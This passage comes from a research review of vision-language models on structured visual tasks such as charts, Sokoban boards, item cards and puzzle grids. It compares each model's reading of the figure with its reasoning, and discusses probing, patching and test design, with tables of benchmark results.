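| Model | Physics | Geometry |
|---|---|---|
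| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61 | 54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 9 | 48 |
| LLaMA-4 Maverick | 7 | 33 |

Jaiswal and colleagues interpret a high recovery rate as a sign that misreading was the obstacle, and a low rate as a sign of weak reasoning. This interpretation makes sense for physics, where most of the models did poorly even when given a correct description.

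But the rates probably overstate the effect of misreading. The researchers' captions cover the physical or geometric principles as well as the objects and numbers, which also makes the reasoning easier. The model might also have solved some of the recovered problems on a second attempt from the image. Gemini's geometry results suggest that the answers varied a lot. Recovering 54% of its failures should have raised its score from 65% to about 84%, but the score rose only to 67%. With the captions, Gemini must therefore have failed many problems that it had solved from the image.

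The researchers also looked at which reasoning errors followed when a model's own caption misdescribed the figure. In physics, about 40% were calculation errors, while in geometry almost half were misapplied concepts. The type of misreading made almost no difference to this mix. That may be because most of the wrong captions contained several types, so the groups largely overlapped. The results don't show that the misreadings caused these errors, which may be the usual mistakes in each subject.

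### Correct rules on a misread board

Games make it easier to see where a wrong answer begins, because a program can check every step. In *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. They gave the models each board as an image and as text.

In one task, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to say where the player starts on a board and what happens after a single move. It predicted the result correctly for 81% of the boards given as text but only 50% of those given as images. In 78% of its wrong answers from images, it also put the player in the wrong starting square, so it had apparently applied the rules to a board it had misread.

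Errors can then carry over from move to move, because each new position depends on the previous one. In sequences of 20 moves, the model had every position correct after five moves in 56.5% of the image versions and 83.7% of the text versions. The model had particular trouble with moves into walls, which should have left the player in place. It made a new error on 22.7% of these moves with images and 7.3% with text.

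The researchers then trained only the parts of the model that process the image, using questions about what is on the board and where. They left the language model unchanged. The table shows accuracy on images before and after this training, with the original accuracy on text for comparison.

| Task | Image, before | Image, after | Text, before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the row and column of a marked square | 23.3% | 90.8% | 83.3% |
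| Predict the result of one move | 50.0% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Track the player over 5 to 20 moves | 43.1% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Solve the puzzle, seeing the board again every few moves | 5.8% | 20.4% | 32.4% |

This is strong evidence that misreading caused many of the later errors, because the part of the model that applies the rules did not change. The share of wrong predictions with a wrong starting square fell from 78% to 6%. Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the board, without any training, also raised the share of solved puzzles to 18.7%.

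The effect of misreading on the final score also depends on how hard the rest of the task is. When Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking had to give a whole Sokoban solution at once, it solved 8.9% of the puzzles from text and 1.3% from images, a difference of 7.6 points. On simple mazes, which it could solve in steps, it scored 84.4% from text and 46.7% from images, a difference of 37.7 points. The gap was larger on mazes because the model had a good chance of solving them if it read them correctly, not because its reading was worse.

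Current leading models read these boards much better. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.2% of the Sokoban puzzles from images in one go and 80.0% from text, while GPT-6.1 solved 61.8% from images and 66.2% from text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that planning is now the main obstacle for both models. GPT-6.1 can still misjudge positions when an image has few visual cues. On mazes with flat colours and no grid lines, it located only 43.3% of the marked squares, and adding row and column numbers raised this to 88.8%.

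### Right answers with misreadings behind them

Errors that cancel out or don't affect the result make a model's reading seem more accurate than it is. Kanade and Ganu (2025), in *Do You See Me*, measured this with 150 IQ-test-style puzzles, most of which ask for the missing part of a pattern. They marked every mistake in the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

The model answered 41% of the puzzles correctly. Of these 62 correct responses, about 18 (29.0%) contained a misreading of the picture, and only about 34 (54.8%) had no errors of any kind.

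These figures are too old to be good evidence about current models, and they may not apply to charts or networks. A model that solves fewer than half of the puzzles probably also gets some right by luck. But researchers have also found wrong written facts behind correct answers about charts, so the problem isn't limited to puzzles.

### Whether models notice a misreading

A model that writes out its reasoning could, in principle, look at the figure again and correct an earlier mistake. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested this by inserting a false statement at the start of the model's reasoning. For charts, the statement gave a wrong number for a bar, line or pie slice whose value was printed on the chart. They counted only questions the model answered correctly both with no inserted statement and with a true one.

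When a false number was inserted, ten open models still gave the right answer to 69.1% of the chart questions on average, and gave the wrong answer that followed from the false number to 19.8%. Accuracy ranged from 38.7% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 98.5% for Gemma-4-26B. It was higher on questions that asked only for a value (74.4%) than on those that required several steps (67.7%). A harmless sentence in the same place left 96.0% of the answers right, so the interruption itself had little effect.

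The models rarely mentioned the conflict. When they gave the false answer, they had almost never questioned the statement. They also made more than half of their corrections without saying so, so searching their reasoning for phrases such as "that can't be right" would miss most corrections.

Models may correct their own misreadings less often than these planted ones. Lyu and colleagues used only facts that the models could probably read correctly and whose values were printed on the chart. If a model misjudges the height of an unlabelled bar, it may well get the same wrong value when it looks again.

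Some corrections come from general knowledge instead of the image. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) describes a model that rejected a false statement about a kite because kites usually fly high. This kind of correction works only when the image shows what people would expect. On a chart with a real but unusual spike, it could replace a correct reading with a wrong one.

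A model may also write that it is checking the image without doing so. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, let models reason about one image and then replaced it with a similar one that had a different answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking answered 88.8% of the questions correctly when given only the new image, but 34.1% after the swap. Models trained to reason at length generally did worse than their ordinary versions. For example, the swap reduced the accuracy of the 32B Qwen3-VL by 48.3 points with this training and 17.9 without it.

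The same request worked much better when it came from the user. When Shi and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking in a new message to look at the image again, its accuracy rose to 85.4%. The model paid more attention to the image after a user's request than after its own remark. The test exaggerates the problem, because images don't normally change halfway through an answer. Still, it suggests that asking the model separately to check the figure is more useful than waiting for it to check on its own.

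Prompting a model to check the image during its reasoning has mixed results. Lyu and colleagues added the sentence "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement. On charts, this raised ERNIE-4.5-VL's share of right answers by 29.5 percentage points but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 14.5. Qwen3.6-35B also treated true statements as suspect, and it got wrong about a fifth of the chart questions it had answered correctly when given the true statement without that sentence.

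Training on examples of successful corrections raised InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on charts from 59.5% to 90.2%, while training on the same questions with true statements raised it only to 71.1%.

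## When the model has the facts and still answers wrongly

A VLM can read two bars of a chart correctly in one request, add the same two numbers correctly in another, and still give a wrong sum when one request requires both. Such composition failures are common in small models that must answer immediately, and less common when those models can write out their steps first.

### Questions built backwards

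If someone writes a question first and lists the facts it requires afterwards, the list may be incomplete. Wang and colleagues, who defined the task state, avoided this in StateLens (September 2026) by starting with the facts:

1. A program takes a chart from *ChartQA*, which comes with a data table and a separate annotation of the marks in the image. It keeps a value only if both sources contain it, for the same series and position, and agree to within 0.01%.
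2. It picks two of the remaining values by a fixed rule, before any model has seen the chart.
3. It writes three questions about the pair, asking which value is larger, how far apart they are, and what they add up to.
4. It calculates the answers from the pair.

This produced 1,077 test questions about 359 charts. Each model received the three requests described earlier, here called Extract (transcribe the two values), Solve (answer from the correct values) and Direct (answer from the chart, with no intermediate values).

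The scoring requires exact matches, without the usual 5% margin. Two formulas then describe how common composition failures are:

share = composition failures / all wrong direct answers

rate = composition failures / questions on which Extract and Solve both succeed

Qwen3.5-9B, for example, gave 370 wrong direct answers. It misread the values in 97 of these cases and failed only the Solve request in 5. It passed both requests in the other 268, which make up 72.4% of its wrong direct answers. It passed both requests on 944 questions in total, so it answered 28.4% of those questions wrongly when asked directly.

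The table gives percentages for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For the "Two steps" column, the researchers included each model's own extraction in its Solve request.

| Model | Extract | Solve | Direct | Two steps | Share | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.1 | 86.8 | 63.5 | 75.1 | 40.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 99.5 | 65.6 | 90.6 | 72.4 | 28.4 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 75.5 | 94.3 | 58.0 | 79.7 | 65.5 | 38.2 |
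| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.3 | 97.6 | 66.6 | 90.7 | 75.6 | 28.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 77.2 | 98.1 | 61.6 | 82.1 | 56.5 | 28.8 |

Answering in two steps raised accuracy by 11.6 to 25.0 percentage points without any training. It was certain to fix every composition failure, because in those cases the Solve request contains the same correct values as before, and the researchers had set the models to give the same output for the same input. The method is still useful in practice, but it depends on the first step producing correct values. When given the chart together with false values, Qwen2.5-VL gave the answer that followed from the false values 45.7% of the time, and Molmo2 did so 38.4% of the time.

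Models could hardly have reached such high Extract scores under exact matching if they had to estimate most of the values from bar heights, so the test mostly measures what happens after a model has read printed numbers. On similar questions about CLEVR's simple three-dimensional objects, where the two values are counts, the rate was 54.2% for Qwen2.5-VL and 57.7% for Molmo2.

### Answering without working

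In the Direct request, the model may not write intermediate values, so it has to find both bars' values and add them inside its layers before it produces the first digit of the sum. In the Solve request, the values are already in the text, so the model only has to add them.

Telling the models to do the first step silently didn't help. Wang and colleagues asked them to identify the two values first, use them, and return only the answer. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point for Qwen3.5 and fell for the other four models. InternVL3.5's score fell mainly because most of its replies were in an invalid format.

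Qwen3.5's results are more evidence that writing out the work matters. On a set of harder questions, it wrote brief calculations in its direct replies to arithmetic and look-up problems. It had passed both Extract and Solve on 218 of these problems, and it answered all 218 correctly. On questions about which of three groups of objects had the middle count, it had passed both on 62 but answered 47 of those incorrectly.

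The researchers also tested two models on 443 questions that people had written for *ChartQA*, and this time the direct request let the models show their working. Composition failures made up 23.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's errors (20 of 87) and 13.3% of Molmo2's (11 of 83). The composition failure rates were 10.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and 12.1% for Molmo2, compared with 20.5% and 38.2% on the constructed questions.

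Permission to write is a likely reason for the drop, but the tests also differ in other ways. Answers to the human-written questions could be off by up to 5%, while the extraction had to include every value the model might need to compare, with the right labels and units. Molmo2 extracted everything correctly for only 120 questions but answered 360 correctly, so some composition failures probably went uncounted because the extraction rule was so strict.

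### Training models to write the facts first

To find out which part of the written working helps, Wang and colleagues trained several copies of each model on 9,993 chart questions, using a different answer format for each copy. They trained only a small set of weights added to the language model and left the vision encoder and connector unchanged. For a sum of 37 and 52, one copy learned to write "89", another wrote "89" followed by the two values, and another wrote the two values followed by "89". The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

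| Model | Untrained | Answer only | Answer, then values | Values, then answer | Values, calculation, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.5 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.6 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 95.0 | 94.2 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 58.0 | 77.9 | 80.4 | 91.8 | 90.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 66.6 | 86.7 | 87.7 | 93.7 | 93.9 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 61.6 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 85.7 | 85.4 |

The copies that wrote the values before the answer did best, whether they wrote them as a bare pair or as a sentence. A model writes in order, so values that come after the answer can't influence it. Another copy, trained to write a meaningless placeholder before the answer, did no better than the answer-only version, so the benefit comes from the values and not from the extra text.

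Formats that put the facts before the answer fixed 90.2% to 99.6% of the original composition failures on the chart questions. Training on the answer alone fixed 58.5% to 82.5% of them. With practice on this type of question, the models evidently learned to do much of the combining without writing anything before the answer.

Writing out the calculation as well as the facts made little difference on problems with two values, but it helped on problems with three. On problems such as (a + b) − c, Qwen2.5-VL scored 68.4% when it wrote only the facts in a sentence and 83.5% when it also wrote the intermediate result.

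Models sometimes answered correctly even when they had the facts wrong. Between 2.7% and 6.3% of the correct chart answers followed a wrong value, rising to between 6.9% and 18.2% on the harder questions. Errors were especially likely to leave the answer correct when the question asked about the middle group. On these questions, Qwen2.5-VL miscounted at least one group in 86 of 400 cases but still named the right group in 72 of those 86.

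### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Writing the facts first repairs many failures, but asking for written reasoning made Qwen3.5 less accurate on the original *ChartQA* test. It answered 86.7% of the 2,500 questions correctly when asked for a word or phrase, 78.6% when told to think step by step, 75.1% in its built-in thinking mode, and 71.4% when asked for the relevant values and then a calculation.

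That last prompt corrected 131 of the 333 wrong direct answers (39%) but made 513 of the 2,167 right ones wrong (24%). At those rates, reasoning on every question would raise accuracy only if more than about 38% of the direct answers were wrong, and on this test 13% were. Many *ChartQA* questions ask for a single number or label that the model can already read, so reasoning has little to correct and adds chances to misread something or to give the answer in a form the scorer rejects.

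Wang and colleagues built Parallax to decide when to trust the reasoning:

1. The model answers once directly and once with written reasoning, in separate requests.
2. If the two answers agree, or either is unusable, the direct answer stands.
3. If they differ, a selector chooses. This is the same model with a small set of extra weights. It sees the chart, the question and both answers, with a label on the one that came from reasoning, but it doesn't see the reasoning itself.
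4. The selector compares the answers in both orders, because models tend to favour an option for its position. The reasoned answer wins only if its average probability is at least 50%.

The selector learned from 4,433 training questions for which exactly one of the two answers was right. The two answers differed on 693 test questions. Parallax corrected 125 wrong answers and replaced 6 right answers with wrong ones, which raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.4%. A perfect selector would have reached only 91.8%, because neither answer was right for most of the remaining errors. On the StateLens questions, the same selector raised accuracy from 65.6% to 91.3% without further training.

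The selector relies on the image less than the researchers suggest when they describe it as checking the answers against the image. Without the chart it still made 127 repairs, though it spoiled 37 right answers instead of 6. Without the question it made 125 repairs and spoiled 34. Many wrong answers must be recognisable from the remaining information, perhaps because they have an odd form or an implausible size. When the label was on the wrong answer, the selector made only 16 repairs. A selector that relies this heavily on such cues might do worse on charts or models whose mistakes look different.

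### Many facts, one decision

Adding two bars' values takes very little reasoning. Dai, Wang and Xie (2026), in *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, tested decisions that depend on many facts at once. Each image in their October study shows up to eight cards, each giving an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. With eight cards, the model must choose three items that stay within the cost and weight budgets, meet the rules on colour and type, and are all compatible with each other. Exactly one of the 56 possible sets is valid.

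Gemma-3-27B, a Google model from 2025, read every card correctly when shown one at a time. When shown all eight cards together, it chose the valid set in 19.75% of the 400 cases. When given the same facts as text, it still chose the valid set in only 33.50%.

The low text score means composition failure can't be the main explanation. Gemma failed 321 cases from the image and solved 134 from text, so it couldn't solve at least 187 of the 321 from text either. In this report's terms, those are reasoning errors. Composition failures account for at most 42% of the 321 failures, and at least 17% if the model read the cards as well in the full image as it did one by one.

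Reading one card at a time is also easier than reading eight. To control for this, Dai and colleagues asked four smaller models about each card while the whole grid was visible. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every fact correctly in 362 of the 400 eight-card images but chose the valid set in only 5.8% of those. InternVL3-8B read every fact correctly in 389 images and chose the valid set in 13.4% of them. The other two models read far fewer images without error. The control did not include Gemma-3-27B.

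Finding the cards wasn't the main obstacle either. When the researchers described three cards and asked which ones they were, Qwen2.5-VL-7B named all three correctly in 97.5% of the eight-card images. It chose the valid set in only 12.25% of those images.

They also applied the rules separately. The next table shows the scores of four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on eight-card images, along with the expected score for random guessing.

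| Rules that apply | Average number of valid sets | Guessing | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and type | 36.3 | 65% | 90–96% |
| Cost and weight | 14.9 | 27% | 37–56% |
| Compatibility | 3.4 | 6% | 12–48% |
| All of them | 1 | 2% | 6–14% |

The models seem to handle colours and types much better than sums or compatibility, but part of that difference comes from the larger number of acceptable answers.

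### An easy shortest path

Dai and colleagues found a similar gap in a route-finding task. Each card describes one edge of a network by its start, end and cost, and the model has to find the lowest-cost path from A to H. The same four models read all 16,000 isolated cards correctly. With 16 cards in one image, they found the path in 13% to 43% of cases.

| Model | From the image | From text |
|---|---|---|
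| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.0% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.5% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.5% | 71.3% |

These networks were much easier than they looked, because a model could have solved every case by joining the three lowest-cost edges. The right path always had three edges, each with a cost of 4 or less, and every other edge cost more than the whole path. The path's edges were also always named Edge 01 to Edge 03. The researchers report the same gap in a stricter version with random names and overlapping costs.

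Like the item cards, these edges are printed as text, so the model doesn't have to trace lines. Gemma-3-12B still scored 31 points higher when given text instead of the image, which shows that an image can be a serious obstacle even when a model can read each part of it. Qwen2.5-VL-3B did worse with text, so the image doesn't hinder every model.

### More working, or a program

In the card experiments, the models had to return only their choice. On 195 of the eight-card images, Dai and colleagues let Qwen3-VL-8B work through the items and rules in writing first. Its valid choices rose from 11 to 94, with 89 invalid choices corrected and 6 valid ones made invalid, but more than half were still invalid. The version of the model trained for long reasoning nearly always reached its token limit before answering, so its near-zero scores are a poor measure of its ability.

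Writing out the facts without reasoning through them did not help. The researchers had four models transcribe all the cards and then choose from their own transcriptions. In another condition, a program used the transcription and a machine-readable copy of the rules to try every possible set. These are the percentages of valid choices with eight cards.

| Model | Direct choice | Transcribe, then choose | Program chooses |
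|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 5.75 | 5.25 | 92.25 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 11.75 | 10.50 | 96.75 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.00 | 10.25 | 89.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.25 | 3.00 | 0.50 |

StateLens gave a different result because its models only had to add or compare two numbers once they had written them down. Here the model still has to search 56 sets. A program does this search without error, as programs solved Liu's largest counting problems when given the correct text.

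The program needs a complete list. Gemma-3-4B left out cards in nearly all of its transcriptions, which explains its 0.50%. Small mistakes mattered less. The program found the valid set from 89.5% of Gemma-3-12B's eight-card transcriptions, even though only 61.5% were exact, because many of the errors were in cards or relations that didn't affect the choice.

### Two ways to look inside a model

The requests so far let researchers compare what a model writes under different conditions. Researchers with access to the model's internal vectors can also check whether those vectors contain a fact while the model answers.

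One method is linear decoding. Researchers record a vector h from some layer for many images whose facts they know, and train a simple classifier on it. For each possible value k, the classifier calculates

score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ

and picks the value with the highest score. Training adjusts only the weights wₖ and bₖ, and the VLM stays as it is. If the classifier then works on new images, the fact is present in the vector in a form that a weighted sum can read. Many papers call such a classifier a linear probe, but it is unrelated to an extraction-only probe.

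The other method, activation patching, changes the vectors. The researcher runs the model on two images, such as one with a red star at (2, 3) and one with the star at (6, 3). During the second run, the researcher replaces some of the vectors with those from the same places in the first run. If the answer switches from (6, 3) to (2, 3), it depends on what those vectors contain. If the answer stays the same, either it doesn't depend on those vectors or the model can get the same information elsewhere.

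### Correct coordinates behind wrong answers

Tartaglini and colleagues used both methods with FUGU, a set of 3,968 questions about 768 simple scatter plots. Each plot has up to 16 marks with different combinations of shape and colour, all at whole-number positions on axes from 0 to 8. The questions ask for the number of marks, the position of one mark, the distance between two, the highest or lowest mark, or the average position.

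Of the three models they examined in detail, InternVL3 14B answered 91.5% of the position questions correctly, LLaMA-3.2 11B 63.9% and LLaVA-OneVision 7B 41.9%. But a linear decoder could recover the position of every mark from each model's vision encoder with 100% accuracy on test images, including those for which the model gave the wrong coordinates.

Decoding was less accurate in the layers of the language model. It dropped sharply and didn't recover in LLaVA-OneVision, but stayed fairly high in InternVL3, which answered best. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that these models lose the information mainly as it passes from vision to language.

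The 100% figure is good evidence that the encoder preserves the position of each mark, but it doesn't show that the encoder relates marks to an axis. For LLaMA-3.2, the decoder received the vectors of all 1,601 image patches together, about two million numbers. Every plot had the same axes, so the decoder could determine the red star's coordinates from its place in the image without having to read a tick label. The positions were also coarse, with only eight possible values in each direction, whereas distinguishing a bar at 37 from one at 38 requires much finer detail.

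The lower accuracy in the language model is also ambiguous. For LLaMA-3.2, the decoder at that stage received only the vectors of the words in the prompt. The model might still have had the coordinates in a form that a weighted sum can't read.

In another experiment, researchers gave the models the correct coordinates as text. LLaMA-3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision improved substantially on the basic tasks overall but still made mistakes. LLaMA-3.2 did not improve at calculating distances, probably because it also had trouble with the squares and square roots. The coordinates lowered accuracy when the models had to judge a correlation or find an outlier on plots with 16 to 128 points. Text is apparently a poor substitute for the picture when the answer depends on an overall pattern.

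Newer models have nearly solved FUGU's position task. GPT-5 answered all the position questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 99.6%.

### Encoder or language model

In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also divided chart reading between the two parts, but they retrained the parts instead of only measuring them. They started with CLIP, an encoder that many VLMs use. CLIP turns images and captions into vectors that are similar when the image and caption match, so researchers can test it on its own by checking which of several captions it matches to a chart.

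On this test, CLIP picked the right caption 48.6% of the time for FigureQA, a set of yes-or-no questions about synthetic charts. Guessing would give 50%. But when the researchers connected the same CLIP to a 13-billion-parameter language model and trained everything except the encoder on 250,000 chart examples, the resulting VLM answered 78.4% of the FigureQA questions correctly. This training failed with random weights in place of CLIP's, so CLIP's vectors must have contained information that the caption test couldn't detect.

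Liu and colleagues then improved CLIP itself by training it to tell true captions from false ones, such as captions with the wrong number. The table shows how much each change helped the 13-billion-parameter VLM. All of these versions kept the encoder frozen during the VLM's own training.

| Version | FigureQA | PlotQA | Average of ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no chart training | 51.2 | 12.6 | 25.9 |
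| Original CLIP, chart training | 78.4 | 41.7 | 53.2 |
| Improved CLIP, chart training | 86.2 | 44.8 | 56.0 |

Most of the gain came from training the connector and the language model, though some may have come from practice with the question format. The better encoder added 2.8 points on average, and 4.7 points in a smaller VLM. With much more chart training, its advantage shrank to about 1 point on two tests but remained about 4 points on a harder one. So a better encoder seems to make some facts easier to extract and to preserve others that the original loses.

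Both studies found more information in the encoder than the models' answers suggested, but Liu and colleagues regard the encoder as a serious limit and Tartaglini and colleagues do not. Differences between the images probably explain much of this disagreement. FUGU's marks are few and far apart, whereas PlotQA's charts can require a reader to follow one dotted line among several and estimate its height to within 5%. Neither study shows that the encoder captured such details, and the best VLM in the table still failed more than half of the PlotQA questions.

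### Why a decodable fact may go unused

A decoder learns from the correct answers which parts of a vector to read. The next layer of the VLM may read different parts. In a very simple case, h has two components, u and v, and u is the true height of a bar. If the next layer calculates

0 × u + 1 × v

then a decoder can recover the height perfectly, but the model's answer doesn't depend on u at all. Patching a different u into the vector would leave the answer unchanged.

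A decoder's failure to find a fact doesn't prove the fact is missing, either. Suppose a model represents "yes" by giving u and v the same sign and "no" by giving them opposite signs. No weighted sum of u and v separates these cases, but a later layer that multiplies u by v can. CLIP's caption test can miss facts in a similar way, because it compares vectors only by their similarity.

In the card task, Dai and colleagues tried to decode whether an item belonged to the valid set, using the vector at the last position of the prompt. With eight cards, the decoders ranked a random item from the valid set above a random other item about 70% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The four models they examined chose the valid set in no more than 12.5% of the eight-card cases. A rough clue, such as a low price, could be enough for a 70% ranking, and ranking items one by one doesn't produce a set that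 meets all the rules, so these results don't show that the models had found the solution and then answered differently.

Patching gave a clearer result. The researchers altered one card so that a wrong item became cheap, light and the right colour but remained incompatible with the others. They selected 99 pairs of four-card images where Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly before the change and wrongly after it. Then, in the altered run, they replaced the vectors for the whole prompt with those from the unaltered image.

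This restored the right choice in 96% of cases at the first layer they tested, 88% at block 24 and only 3% at block 27. Vectors from an unrelated image restored it in none of the cases at the first layer and 2% at block 27. The choice therefore depends on the content of the prompt vectors up to about block 24, and by block 27 the model has apparently already extracted the relevant information from them.

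The repairs don't show that the solution was already present in the failed runs, because the new vectors came from an image without the tempting card. The patches in FUGU also replaced whole vectors, which carry much more than a mark's coordinates. To show that a model uses the fact a decoder finds, researchers would have to change only the component the decoder reads and see whether the answer changes to match.

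## What this means for testing multimodal models on structured tasks

A single accuracy score doesn't show whether a VLM misread the chart, graph or map, miscalculated or got lucky. The score also depends on how the testers chose the questions, wrote the reference answers and set the margin of error. Testers can separate most of these influences only by asking each question in more than one way.

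### Puzzles meant to test reasoning

ARC is a set of puzzles made of small coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. People did much better on these puzzles than VLMs, and many researchers took this as a sign that the models reason poorly.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, which appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, tested this interpretation on three similar sets of puzzles. They compared the usual method, in which the model gets all the images at once, with a two-stage one:

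1. The model describes each image in words. It sees only one image at a time, so the description can't give away the rule that connects them.
2. The model receives the puzzle together with the descriptions and solves it.

| Puzzles | Model | Solved from images | Solved with its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.1% | 20.1% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

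LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker model than GPT-4o, solved 82.5% of the ACRE puzzles using descriptions GPT-4o wrote. GPT-4o solved 93.0% of them from the images.

The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on 200 puzzles and assigned each wrong answer to the first step that went wrong. These are the totals for the three sets:

| Outcome | From images | With own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 104 |
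| Perception error | 103 | 62 |
| Reasoning error | 17 | 34 |

Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception, and the share in the first column is 86%. But the descriptions removed 41 perception errors and only 24 wrong answers, while reasoning errors doubled. Each failure is counted only under its first error, so when a model misreads a grid, the count can miss that it would also have got the rule wrong.

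The study shows that a low score on such puzzles isn't enough to establish weak reasoning, and that most of the gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o on ACRE came from differences in how well they read the images. It doesn't show that the models reason well. GPT-4o still failed four out of five Mini-ARC puzzles when given the descriptions, and about a third of the failures that the researchers examined there were reasoning errors.

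The paper overstates its case by attributing the whole improvement to better perception. Writing out the facts before answering also helps a model combine them, as it did for the small models that had to add the values of two bars. Giving the models correct descriptions written by people would have been a cleaner test. Both models are now old, so the 80% result is weak evidence about current ones.

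### The parts of a sound test

Five additions to a plain accuracy score would catch most of the problems described so far.

| Part of the test | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The same problem as an image and as text | Blaming the model's reasoning for its misreadings |
| An extraction score beside the answer score | Overlooking misreadings that happen to leave the answer right |
| Exact transcription beside F1 | Trusting a transcription that is 98% right but has one fatal error |
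| Difficulty varied separately in the drawing and in the calculation | Confusing a crowded figure with a hard problem |
| Repeated trials | Mistaking a lucky attempt for a reliable ability |

*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) is a good example of the first part. Ten models had to solve 128 maximum-flow problems without extended reasoning, with each problem given as an adjacency matrix, as a drawing and as both together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

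| Model | Matrix | Drawing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 73.4 | 95.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0 | 71.9 | 97.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 71.1 | 99.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.3 | 39.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.6 | 55.5 | 59.4 |

The first three models solved nearly all of the problems when given the matrix but failed a quarter of them when given only the drawings, so using drawings alone could lead testers to underestimate them. Nine of the ten models did better with the matrix than with the drawings, but Qwen3.5 9B did much worse, so text isn't always the easier form. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse with the drawings and matrix together than with the matrix alone.

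A tester can make the drawing harder to read by redrawing the same network with more crossings, which leaves the calculation and the correct answer unchanged. To vary the calculation, the tester can keep every arrow in place and change only the capacities. The answers should stay about the same size, because models make more mistakes on calculations with large results.

The extraction score needs some caution too, since a model may read a figure differently when it only has to transcribe it.

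### Right once and right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer simple questions correctly. Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill with small changes, such as a different picture or different names. Each model answered every question six times.

If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that four answers picked from the six are all right is

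C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to pick four things from n. This is 1 for six right answers, 5/15 or one third for five, and 1/15 for four. The score for a group is the product of the values for its four questions, so a single wrong answer among 24 lowers it from 1 to one third.

| Model | Right on a single attempt | Right consistently |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
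| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |

The five best models averaged 86% on the stricter score. Across all 18 models in the main comparison, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time. Repeating a question exposes inconsistent answers, but a tester also needs variants of the question to find consistent failures, because a model may fail on one picture every time and get three similar ones right.

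These scores don't show how reliable the models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions in the final groups right, but nobody measured how consistent they were over repeated attempts.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The 73% is partly due to 58% of the questions including an image, but perception errors are still more common than that alone would explain.

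More reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. On average, the models gained 5.0 points on charts and graphs and 1.9 points on counting. The models had no tools in this test. The chart figure is rough because there were only seven groups of chart questions.

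### The same question with new data

A model may answer a question about a published chart correctly because the chart was in its training data, or because one answer is much more likely than the others. *Chartographer* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested for such shortcuts by changing the chart's data and keeping the question the same.

The researchers took 440 questions from ChartQA, CharXiv and ChartMuseum. A vision-language model turned each chart into a data file and plotting code, and people checked the difficult cases. A program then drew ten versions of each chart with new data and worked out the new answers. The researchers also redrew each chart with its original data, to check that redrawing didn't make it harder to read. The table gives average accuracy for nine proprietary and six open models.

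| Source of the charts | Models | Original | Redrawn, same data | Redrawn, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ChartQA* | Proprietary | 91.6% | 92.2% | 88.6% |
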